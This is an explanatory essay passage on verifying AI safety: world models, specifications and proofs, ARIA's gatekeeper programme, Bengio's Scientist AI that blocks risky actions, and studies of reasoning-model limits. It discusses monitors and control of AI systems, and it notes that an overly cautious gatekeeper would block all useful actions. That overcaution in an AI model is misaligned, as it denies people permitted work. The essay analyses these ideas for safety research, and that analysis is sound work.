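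Dalrymple and colleagues want a world model because without one, engineers can verify only how a system's outputs depend on its inputs, not what those outputs cause. They accept several kinds of guarantee, including a proof, an upper bound on the probability of harm, and an estimate that approaches such a bound with more computation. They also require the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. No verifier can confirm that it does, because an effect nobody thought of will be missing from the model too.

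### Grading the three parts

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | A pool of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard tests |
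| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten formal rules for limited properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Logic, with neural networks to recognise some concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds | Parts that AI wrote and people audited | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
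| 6 | – | Handwritten formal rules for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Such sampling, starting where failures seem likely |
| 8 | – | – | The same, with a bound on what a finite run has missed |
| 9 | – | – | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

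They think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. However, a level 10 proof can use a level 1 world model, which makes it a readable proof about a simulator that nobody understands. Mathematics is roughly at level 5 in the first column because a theorem holds whatever the world is like, which helps explain why provers have made so much progress there.

### When doubt about the model outweighs the proof

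Suppose engineers prove that a controller has at most a one in a million chance of causing a serious accident this year if their world model is right. They are 99% sure that it is right. If it is wrong, they think the chance of an accident is 0.1. The overall probability is then at most:

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.000001 + 0.001 ≈ 0.001

The total risk is about one in a thousand. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong, which contributes about a thousand times as much risk as the proof allows. Even a proof with a bound of one in a billion would hardly change the total. To reduce it to two in a million, the engineers would have to be 99.999% sure of the model, and they would need measurements and experience to be that sure.

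The proof may still be worth having. If the controller would otherwise have had a 1% chance of an accident even in a world that matched the model, the total risk would have been about 1.1%, and the proof cuts it to about 0.1%. The remaining risk comes from differences between the model and the world, so reducing it further requires something other than this proof.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that guarantees should reflect doubts about the model. In their simplest example, the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, so a proof about n steps justifies a confidence of at least (1 − ε)^n. If each step is a minute and ε is one in a million, this bound is 99.86% for a day but only 59% for a year. These figures are conservative, since a wrong model doesn't always lead to an accident.

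They suggest approving a system for a limited time and then verifying it again. This helps if the engineers also check whether the plant has changed. If the engineers only rerun the proof with the same model, 365 daily guarantees of 99.86% multiply to the same 59%.

### The specification gap

The clogged vent is an example of the world-model gap, the difference between what a model predicts and what happens. A guarantee can also fail because of the specification gap, the difference between what the specification requires and what people want. Even if the proof were correct and the model of the plant accurate, the controller could keep the pressure below 8 bar by venting toxic gas over the neighbouring town.

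A measure that normally tracks what people want can stop doing so when a system optimises for it, an effect known as Goodhart's law. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want specifications that a system can satisfy completely. Once a controller meets the specification "keep the pressure below 8 bar", lowering the pressure further does not improve its score, as it always would if the specification were "make the pressure as low as possible".

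It is much harder to specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who receives it, and people disagree about borderline cases. Learning the specification from human behaviour doesn't remove the difficulty, because many sets of preferences can explain the same behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues think AI could help by finding cases where two proposed specifications give different results, which people could then discuss. This seems useful, but it can't help with cases that both specifications get wrong.

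A whole system is sometimes easier to specify than its parts. Nobody has a formal definition of what a pedestrian looks like in a camera image, but engineers can state that a car must keep a certain distance from every object. They can then work out how large the camera system's errors can be before the car breaks that rule.

### The claim that proof is the only path

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the much stronger claim that proof is the only way to guarantee control of AI that matches or exceeds people. They would use AI to discover useful algorithms, turn these into programs that carry proofs, and require powerful hardware to run only such programs. They expect that the deployed programs will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of neural networks look too messy to verify.

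The talk *Provably Safe AI* gives a toy example. A network learned to add numbers, software extracted a Python program from it, and a proof in Dafny showed that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those that weren't in the training data. Such a proof would be a great improvement on testing the network, provided the program is used in the network's place. But few tasks can be defined as exactly as addition.

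Tegmark and Omohundro argue that even a superintelligent AI "can't do what's provably impossible". This holds in mathematics, but a proof about a machine shows only what is impossible in a model of that machine. Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by interfering with the physical hardware. The proposed remedy is to verify the hardware too, down to sensors and memory chips, and to make any tampering detectable. Verifying each layer prevents some attacks, but the proof about the lowest layer still depends on measurements of real materials.

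The two researchers compare their proposal to drug regulation, in which companies must convince experts that a drug is safe. The comparison seems to weaken their case, because regulators rely mainly on clinical trials, not proofs.

### Verifying a neural network

A neural controller can't always be replaced by a simpler program, so researchers also try to verify networks directly. The difficulties with learned systems fall into five groups, all of which arise in a car's automatic emergency brake:

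- Environment: nobody knows in advance how many people and vehicles will be nearby, or how they will behave.
- Specification: "keep a safe distance" is easy to formalise, but "recognise a pedestrian" isn't.
- The learned component: it may have millions of weights and take in hundreds of thousands of pixels, and it may change with further training.
- Computation: most tools answer yes-or-no questions about much smaller systems, and the brake also raises questions about probabilities.
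- Design: engineers would prefer to build a correct component from the start, with safeguards during use for situations they couldn't foresee.

Most work on verifying networks concerns the third and fourth groups. The property most often verified is local robustness. Suppose a network reports a closed valve in an image x₀. For a small number ε, the network is locally robust at x₀ if it also reports a closed valve in every image where each pixel's brightness is within ε of its value in x₀.

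The guarantee covers far more images than anyone could test, but they are all nearly identical. If ε is one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, moving the camera slightly will usually produce an image outside the guarantee, because pixels at the edge of the valve change by much more than one step. The property also doesn't require the valve in x₀ to be closed, so a network can satisfy it while giving the same wrong answer for all of these images.

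A small example shows why verification is hard. A network has one input x, between −1 and 1, and two hidden units. The units are ReLUs, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with 0. They compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and the network outputs their sum. Engineers want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5.

A quick method bounds each unit separately. Each can reach 1, so the method gives an upper limit of 2 for the output, and the proof fails. A more careful method splits the problem into two cases. If x is positive, the second unit is 0 and the output is x. If x is negative, the first unit is 0 and the output is −x. The output is at most 1 in both cases, so the property holds.

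Each additional ReLU can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 of them could have 2^300, or about 10^90. Good tools rule out most cases without examining them, but Guy Katz and his colleagues proved in 2017 that the general problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, which makes it essentially as hard as satisfiability. It is at least as hard because ReLU networks can compute logical operations. When a and b are 0 or 1, max(0, a + b − 1) is 1 only if both are 1, which is "and", while 1 − a is "not". A tool that could quickly verify every ReLU network could therefore quickly solve every satisfiability problem.

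An annual competition has compared these tools since 2020. One long-standing set of problems uses aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 hidden units each. A typical property is that if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn. This property covers a range of situations, not just inputs close to one example. Another set uses a much larger network, VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. The tools have to prove that it is robust to changes ranging from a single pixel to the whole image.

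A large network can be manageable if the changes are small enough, so size alone isn't the obstacle. But even a complete proof about the collision-avoidance network covers only its advice. Proving that a strong right turn prevents a collision also requires a world model that describes how both aircraft move.

### The case against strong guarantees

Sceptics point out that engineers have used formal verification for decades without producing guarantees of the kind Tegmark and Omohundro want. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, for example, engineers used formal tools to check the design of a landing computer. The check could find design errors but couldn't rule out a defective transistor, and nobody proved that the rover would land safely.

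Biology is even harder to model. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the speaker said that modelling the effects of arbitrary DNA would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Even a perfect model would need detailed measurements of a particular body to predict anything about it.

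Another objection is that proving a program resists attack is much easier than proving it never harms anything else. The first proof is mostly about the program, while the second would have to cover every other system the program might affect, including undiscovered bugs in those systems. Finally, a buyer who receives a valid proof about a DNA synthesiser must still establish that the machine in the laboratory is the one the proof describes.

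Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. This is right, and a good reason to write models down. They also argue that if nobody can model the world well enough to guarantee that a system meets a specification, then presumably nobody can ensure it by any other method. That goes too far, because doctors have long used general anaesthetics reliably without fully understanding how they work.

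They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, it must be possible to model the world accurately. That doesn't quite follow either, because a guarantee has to cover every plan an attacker might try, while the attacker needs only one that works. A person also might not be able to audit the AI's own model.

### Conservative models, monitors and narrow domains

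The model will be imperfect, and the better replies are ways to limit the resulting damage. One is to make the model conservative by allowing the plant to keep anywhere from 90% to 95% of its pressure each minute, rather than assuming exactly 90%. The proof then requires the controller to add at most 0.4 bar a minute, since 0.95 × 8 + 0.4 = 8, and it remains correct when the vent partly clogs, as long as the plant keeps no more than 95% of its pressure.

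When the vent is clear, however, a controller limited to adding 0.4 bar a minute can't hold the pressure above 4 bar, which may be too low to run the plant. A limit that varies with the current pressure would work better, but the proof would then also depend on the pressure sensor being accurate.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend something similar for people, whose behaviour is too complicated to predict. The model gives a set of actions a person might take, and the verifier has to establish safety for all of them. If the set is too large, though, nothing is provably safe. For example, another driver could always swerve into a self-driving car, so the car could never be proved safe to drive under a model that allows other drivers to do anything.

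A second reply is to monitor the model's predictions during use. If the pressure is 7 bar and 0.8 bar is added, the original model predicts 7.1 bar a minute later. With the clogged vent the pressure would be 7.45 bar, so software could detect the difference and hand control to a simpler backup. Starting from 8 bar, the warning would come too late, because the pressure would reach 8.4 bar within the same minute. Monitoring therefore works best with a safety margin and a trustworthy backup. Dalrymple and colleagues stress the need for the backup, since nobody can just switch off the controller of a moving car.

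Monitoring reduces the larger term in the earlier calculation, which no improvement in the proof could do. If monitoring prevents 99% of the accidents that a wrong model would cause, that term falls from one in a thousand to one in 100,000, and the total falls to about 11 in a million.

The third reply is to choose domains where good models exist. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. Limiting the proof to a fixed list of sequences avoids much of the sceptics' objection, because such a proof requires no model of the human body. But it also provides much less protection, since a new pathogen won't be on the list.

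### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple designed, is the largest attempt to put these ideas into practice. It is a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. Innovate UK KTN's *Safeguarded AI* describes the programme's original aim as building a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. ARIA planned to fund mathematical tools, specialised machine learning and applications. In April 2025, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* announced that nine teams would work on the applications.

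In November 2025, shortly before the deadline for full proposals, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of the plan. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. He also thought ARIA would more likely than not have selected none of the applicants.

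In 2026 ARIA also dropped the planned second phase of physical applications and moved its main focus to cybersecurity, though the existing projects could finish. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director. In the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann gives two reasons for the changes. One is the speed of AI progress, which led ARIA to move £18 million from machine learning to the tools. The other is that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

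The tools are meant to let large numbers of AI agents write models, specifications and proofs in a shared formal language, with a database that accepts a change only if its proof passes a check. Ammann also wants AI to find certificates, compact mathematical objects that are hard to discover but easy to check. A very simple certificate is the observation that a pressure of at most 8 bar never rises above 8 bar. A certificate for a neural network that controls a power grid might be another neural network.

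ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that eight cybersecurity projects will share £22 million. Their targets include code on millions of Android devices and software that contains AI agents. This choice has good precedent in an earlier DARPA programme, which produced formally verified software that withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a helicopter. The world-model gap is also relatively small in cybersecurity, because a program's surroundings consist largely of other programs, which have exact definitions.

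The physical projects have produced less so far. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes and began working with industrial partners. This is sensible groundwork, but ARIA doesn't seem to have announced a deployed AI system with a guarantee about physical outcomes. The programme ends in late 2027, so it will probably provide much better evidence about verifying software than about verifying physical systems such as power stations.

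Ammann acknowledges that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people will have to concentrate on the specifications and assumptions. She lists as an open problem how outsiders can know that a proof applies to the system in front of them. For scientific subjects such as climate and epidemics, she suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness, although a consistent model of an epidemic can still be wrong.

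### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, proposes addressing doubts about the model by considering many models at once. His Scientist AI would have no goals of its own. It would generate theories that could explain the available data and estimate the probability that a given statement is true. In 2025 he founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it.

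The statements are explicit, so people can read them. The system also has to distinguish "the vent is clear" from "an engineer wrote that the vent is clear", which a language model that only imitates text can easily confuse. For safety, the most important statement is "this proposed action will cause harm". Another AI could suggest actions, and the Scientist AI would block any whose probability of harm was too high.

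Suppose the plant's controller wants to raise the pressure, and three theories fit the data:

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Probability of harm if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| The vent is clear | 0.90 | 0.000001 |
| The vent is partly clogged | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| The pressure sensor is faulty | 0.01 | 0.3 |

The average probability of harm is about 0.0039, most of which comes from the least likely theory. A rule that blocks actions above 0.01 would allow this one. In 2024, Bengio and several colleagues studied more cautious rules. Under one of them, the system multiplies each theory's probability by the probability of harm under that theory, then finds the theory with the highest product. Here that is the faulty sensor theory, under which the probability of harm is 0.3, so the system blocks the action until somebody has checked the sensor.

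They proved that such rules eventually give a valid upper bound on harm if the data consist of independent observations of the same kind. For other data, they use the fact that, under Bayesian updating, a true theory that is on the list from the start has at most a 5% chance of ever falling below 5% of its initial probability. A system can therefore discard only the theories that fall below that threshold and use the highest probability of harm among the rest. There is at least a 95% chance that the true risk will never exceed this figure.

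The researchers tested their rules in a small simulated game in which some choices cause an explosion. For a chemical plant, there would be too many possible theories to list. Dalrymple and colleagues describe how a neural network could learn to sample theories in proportion to their probability, with errors that should shrink with more training. But an engineer can't work out how large the errors are now from a guarantee that they will eventually shrink.

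A system can also be too cautious. Almost any action is dangerous according to some theory, so a system that gives weight to too many theories will block everything. The 95% guarantee also still requires the true theory to be on the list. If the real problem is a crack in the pressure vessel and no listed theory includes cracks, the system may assign a very high probability to the vent being clear.

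## What the requirement costs in capability

A gatekeeper that blocks nearly every action is safe but useless. Critics of formal semantics expect a milder form of this problem in any system that must reason with defined truth conditions. They expect it to be less capable than its rivals, so few people will use it, however trustworthy it is.

### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument for this view is only two pages long. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, looks back on 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that exploit computation win in the end, by a large margin. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, starts from the falling cost of computing. Researchers tend to plan as if they will always have today's computers, which leaves human knowledge as almost the only way to improve a program. But slightly later than a typical project ends, far more computation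 becomes available. He thinks the same thing then happens each time:

1. Researchers build their knowledge into a system.
2. This always helps in the short term, and they find it satisfying.
3. In the long run progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge even gets in the way.
4. A breakthrough comes from the opposite approach, which scales up search and learning.

| Field | What researchers built in | What won |
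|---|---|---|
| Chess | Human understanding of the game | Deep search, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 |
| Go | Human knowledge, to avoid search | Search and learning from self-play, 20 years later |
| Speech recognition | Words, phonemes and the vocal tract | Statistical models, then deep learning |
| Vision | Edges and simple shapes | Deep networks with few built-in assumptions |

Sutton argues that knowledge and computation conflict in practice, though they needn't, because working on one leaves less time for the other, and built-in knowledge complicates a method in ways that make it harder to scale. He also thinks the contents of minds are too complex to write down, so designers should build in only the methods that can discover them.

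Cyc's history fits this well, but the two games don't count against formal semantics, because the handwritten part that lost was advice about how to play well. "The white king is in check" has exact truth conditions, and a chess program needs them to search through positions that nobody has played. Chiatti and colleagues point out that AlphaGo likewise represents the state of the game explicitly, and that the rules limit the moves its network can propose.

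In speech and vision, nobody had exact rules, and handwritten definitions worked less well than learned ones. The lesson therefore seems to be about handwritten knowledge, and it is evidence against formal semantics mainly in subjects that lack exact rules, as most do.

### Learning a representation with defined meanings

Russell points out that science is a well-defined representation learned from data, which suggests an answer to Sutton's argument. If machines could also learn such representations, cheaper computation would improve them too, and the argument would no longer favour systems that lack them.

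This argument is a good reply to the claim that designers must choose between learning and semantics, but it is weaker as a prediction about machines. Scientists spent centuries arguing about what their terms meant, whereas ordinary training rewards only the output. A network can also take reasoning shortcuts, satisfying the logical constraints while giving its concepts the wrong meanings.

Language models that write programs may come closer. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles in which a system sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. An earlier program, DreamCoder, searched for short programs in a special-purpose language to solve such puzzles. The system in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) instead has a general language model describe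 the patterns in English and then write a Python function for the rule. Nobody writes the rule or designs a special language by hand, but the function's behaviour is still precisely defined, and anyone can test it on the example grids before using it on a new one.

### Russell's forecast so far

Russell forecast a return to modular, well-defined systems in the decade from 2022, which has more than five years left. At the time, he called language systems' understanding "brittle and often parrot-like". He also thought it overly optimistic to suggest that more data or computing power would be enough for general-purpose AI.

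Progress since then has mostly gone against him. At the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, OpenAI's model reached the gold-medal standard in ordinary prose and Aristotle did so in Lean, so formal proof was no handicap, but it clearly wasn't necessary either. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles, the best score rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 92.5% in July 2026. One of Russell's reasons was that a system needs prior knowledge to generalise from a few examples. Language models evidently get a lot of that knowledge from training, without anyone stating it in logic. (Some systems for these puzzles write code, so a high score isn't always the work of a network alone.)

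The best evidence in his favour is that leading systems now run programs, call solvers and use proof checkers. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) reports on two open models that can run code while they reason about mathematics. Variables and results are saved between runs, so a model can inspect and extend an earlier calculation. GPT-OSS-120B ran code on 99.7% of the problems and MiniMax-M2.7 on 66.4%. Both scored 99.2% on one competition, and their scores were within about a percentage point of each other on two harder sets, so the model that used code more often had little advantage.

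Russell was right that exact, modular components would matter, but so far he has been wrong about what would control them. He expected networks mainly to handle perception, whereas in most of today's systems a network chooses what to compute, writes the program and interprets the result.

### Whether these systems are already neurosymbolic

Chiatti and colleagues would probably give the forecast a higher score. They say the symbolic part of a neurosymbolic system can be any computer program, including one that a language model uses as a tool. AlphaProof and chatbots that run code already meet this definition, and Chiatti and colleagues find the same pattern in the ordinary software that companies put around their neural networks.

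This definition is so broad that a chatbot with a calculator would count as neurosymbolic, as would nearly every commercial AI product. A forecast that AI will become neurosymbolic could therefore hardly be wrong. The definition also no longer reflects the reason for wanting symbols. A Python interpreter determines exactly what happens when a program sets "pressure" to 9, but not whether that variable has anything to do with the pressure in the chemical plant.

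The claim is much more convincing for AlphaProof, whose network can contribute to a proof only by proposing steps in Lean. A chatbot can answer without running code, and it states most of its conclusions in English. Chiatti and colleagues acknowledge that its reliability depends on which tool it selects and how it combines the results, that both steps are often brittle, and that an early mistake can spread to later steps. For someone who has to rely on the system, which conclusions pass through the formal part matters more than whether the whole system deserves the label.

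### *The Illusion of Thinking*

Perhaps the most famous evidence that networks need formal help comes from Apple, and DARPA's CLARA programme cites it. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle whose size they could vary:

- Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of n disks to another peg, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^n − 1 moves.
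- Checker Jumping: swap n red and n blue checkers in a row, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- River Crossing: take n actors and their agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there.
- Blocks World: rearrange stacks of blocks.

The models did well on small puzzles, then worse, and beyond some size they almost always failed. On the Tower of Hanoi, this collapse began at seven or eight disks. Near that point the models also wrote less reasoning, though they had plenty of room for more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues tried supplying the algorithm on two puzzles, and it made no real difference. This is surprising because the model then only had to follow instructions.

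In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment mostly written by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) made three main criticisms. Lawsen was plainly right that Shojaee and colleagues had marked models as failing River Crossing puzzles that have no solution, those with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. Lawsen also argued that models cut long answers short to save space. Finally, Lawsen reported that several models did very well on the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi when asked for a program that prints the moves, but admits running too few trials for firm statistics.

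In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible puzzles and all towers of more than 12 disks. They also gave good evidence that the models weren't merely stopping early to save space. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255, whereas a model that was only saving space would have stopped without making a wrong move. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested this directly by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still struggled from about eight disks. But it solved River Crossing with as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four, and had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, so a large puzzle can evidently be easier than a small one with few solutions.

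Shojaee and colleagues didn't allow tools because they wanted to test reasoning, and they compare a model that uses code to a student who wants to use software in a calculus exam. The rule is fair for an exam, but the owners of a chemical plant care about what the whole system can do. For them, the most useful result in this dispute may be that the same models could write the program.

### What newer models can do

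Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, think the models understood the puzzles and failed to carry out the steps. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the number of steps that a model can complete with probability s is:

H = ln s / ln p

A model that gets 99% of its steps right has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps in a row. At 99.9%, the number rises to about 693. A small improvement per step therefore allows a much longer task, and performance can collapse suddenly as tasks get longer without any sudden loss of understanding.

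To test execution alone, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then asked them to keep a running total as the researchers named one word after another. GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one go, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. In models that answered without reasoning first, earlier mistakes in the context made new ones more likely. Reasoning models didn't have this problem.

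Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found another departure from the formula. In Checker Jumping, most steps were almost free of errors, but at a few of them a model was wrong more than half the time, so a majority vote doesn't help there. They had the model look several moves ahead when its votes disagreed, and GPT-5.2 then solved 80% of puzzles with 17 checkers of each colour, which take 323 moves. Shojaee and colleagues had reported collapse at around four of each colour, or 24 moves. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Pushkin and Abbé supplied the strategy and used software to divide up the task, though GPT-5.2 itself had no tools.

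The collapse still occurs, but in different places. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle. GPT-5 Pro passed about 80% of the tests, including satisfiability problems at all six difficulty levels, yet no model solved a Sudoku above the easiest level. Some of those failures may be formatting errors, since any departure from the required format counted as a failure.

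Better neural networks may never be a sensible substitute for a program on long, exact tasks. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves. To have a 50% chance of finishing without a mistake, a model would need an error rate below one in 1.5 million per move. A correct program of a few lines solves the puzzle for any number of disks.

### The same model with and without a formal component

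In Lawsen's informal test, models used fewer than 5,000 tokens (words or word fragments) to write a program that lists the moves for 15 disks. Listing the moves directly would take about 328,000 tokens, at ten tokens per move. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) makes the general point that, for any limit on the length of a text, some problems are so large that a model can solve them within the limit only by using a tool.

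Tools don't always help this much. In *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), a kind of network with a small internal state learned to use an external memory. It then handled logical graphs of 1,000 nodes, but performed much worse on towers taller than those in its training.

When problems are stated in ordinary language, the gains are less consistent. In the studies of insurance claims and written reasoning, the effect of adding a solver or other formal checks to a model ranged from a loss of about three percentage points in accuracy to a gain of 34. The largest gain was not entirely due to logic, since a model that simply reviewed its own answers did just as well on that task. Much of the gain on travel insurance came from people correcting the formulas.

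The bigger loss is in coverage. Accepting only the tax answers that passed VeriCoT's check would have raised accuracy by about seven percentage points, but it would have meant discarding 85% of the answers. Nobody seems to have published a large comparison that gives a leading model the same computing budget with and without a formal component and reports accuracy, cost and coverage together. Without one, claims that formal semantics generally helps or hurts are mostly guesses.

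### Capability and assurance are separate claims

Suppose one controller for the chemical plant chooses the right shutdown sequence 99% of the time and gives no sign when it is wrong. Another finds a provably safe sequence 95% of the time and otherwise calls an operator. In 1,000 shutdowns, the first makes 10 mistakes without warning and the second calls an operator 50 times. The first is more capable, but the owners could reasonably prefer the second, provided its model of the plant is accurate and an operator can respond in time.

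For this reason, the Olympiad and ARC-AGI-2 results have little bearing on the argument about assurance, though they do refute the claim that networks can't reason well without formal semantics. A system that gets 92.5% of its puzzles right still gets about one in 13 wrong, and you can't tell from the score which ones. Sutton's essay doesn't address assurance either, because it is about what makes systems powerful, and a constraint such as a pressure limit isn't meant to make a controller more capable.

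Capability still matters, because refusing a more capable system can do harm. If a hospital chooses a system with formal semantics for the extra assurance, and turns down a network that finds more tumours than any such system, some patients will die of tumours the network would have found.

The loss in capability depends on where the requirement applies. Demanding truth conditions for everything inside the system would rule out nearly all the most capable models. Checking outputs leaves the network unchanged, and the check can take very little computation when the rules are exact. For example, Utsho and colleagues' checker for the Tower of Hanoi is 16 lines long and does a small, fixed amount of work per move.

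Even a checker this simple needs careful review. In Checker Jumping, a piece may jump only over a piece of the other colour, but the published checker tests only whether there is a piece to jump over, so it would accept an illegal jump over a piece of the same colour.
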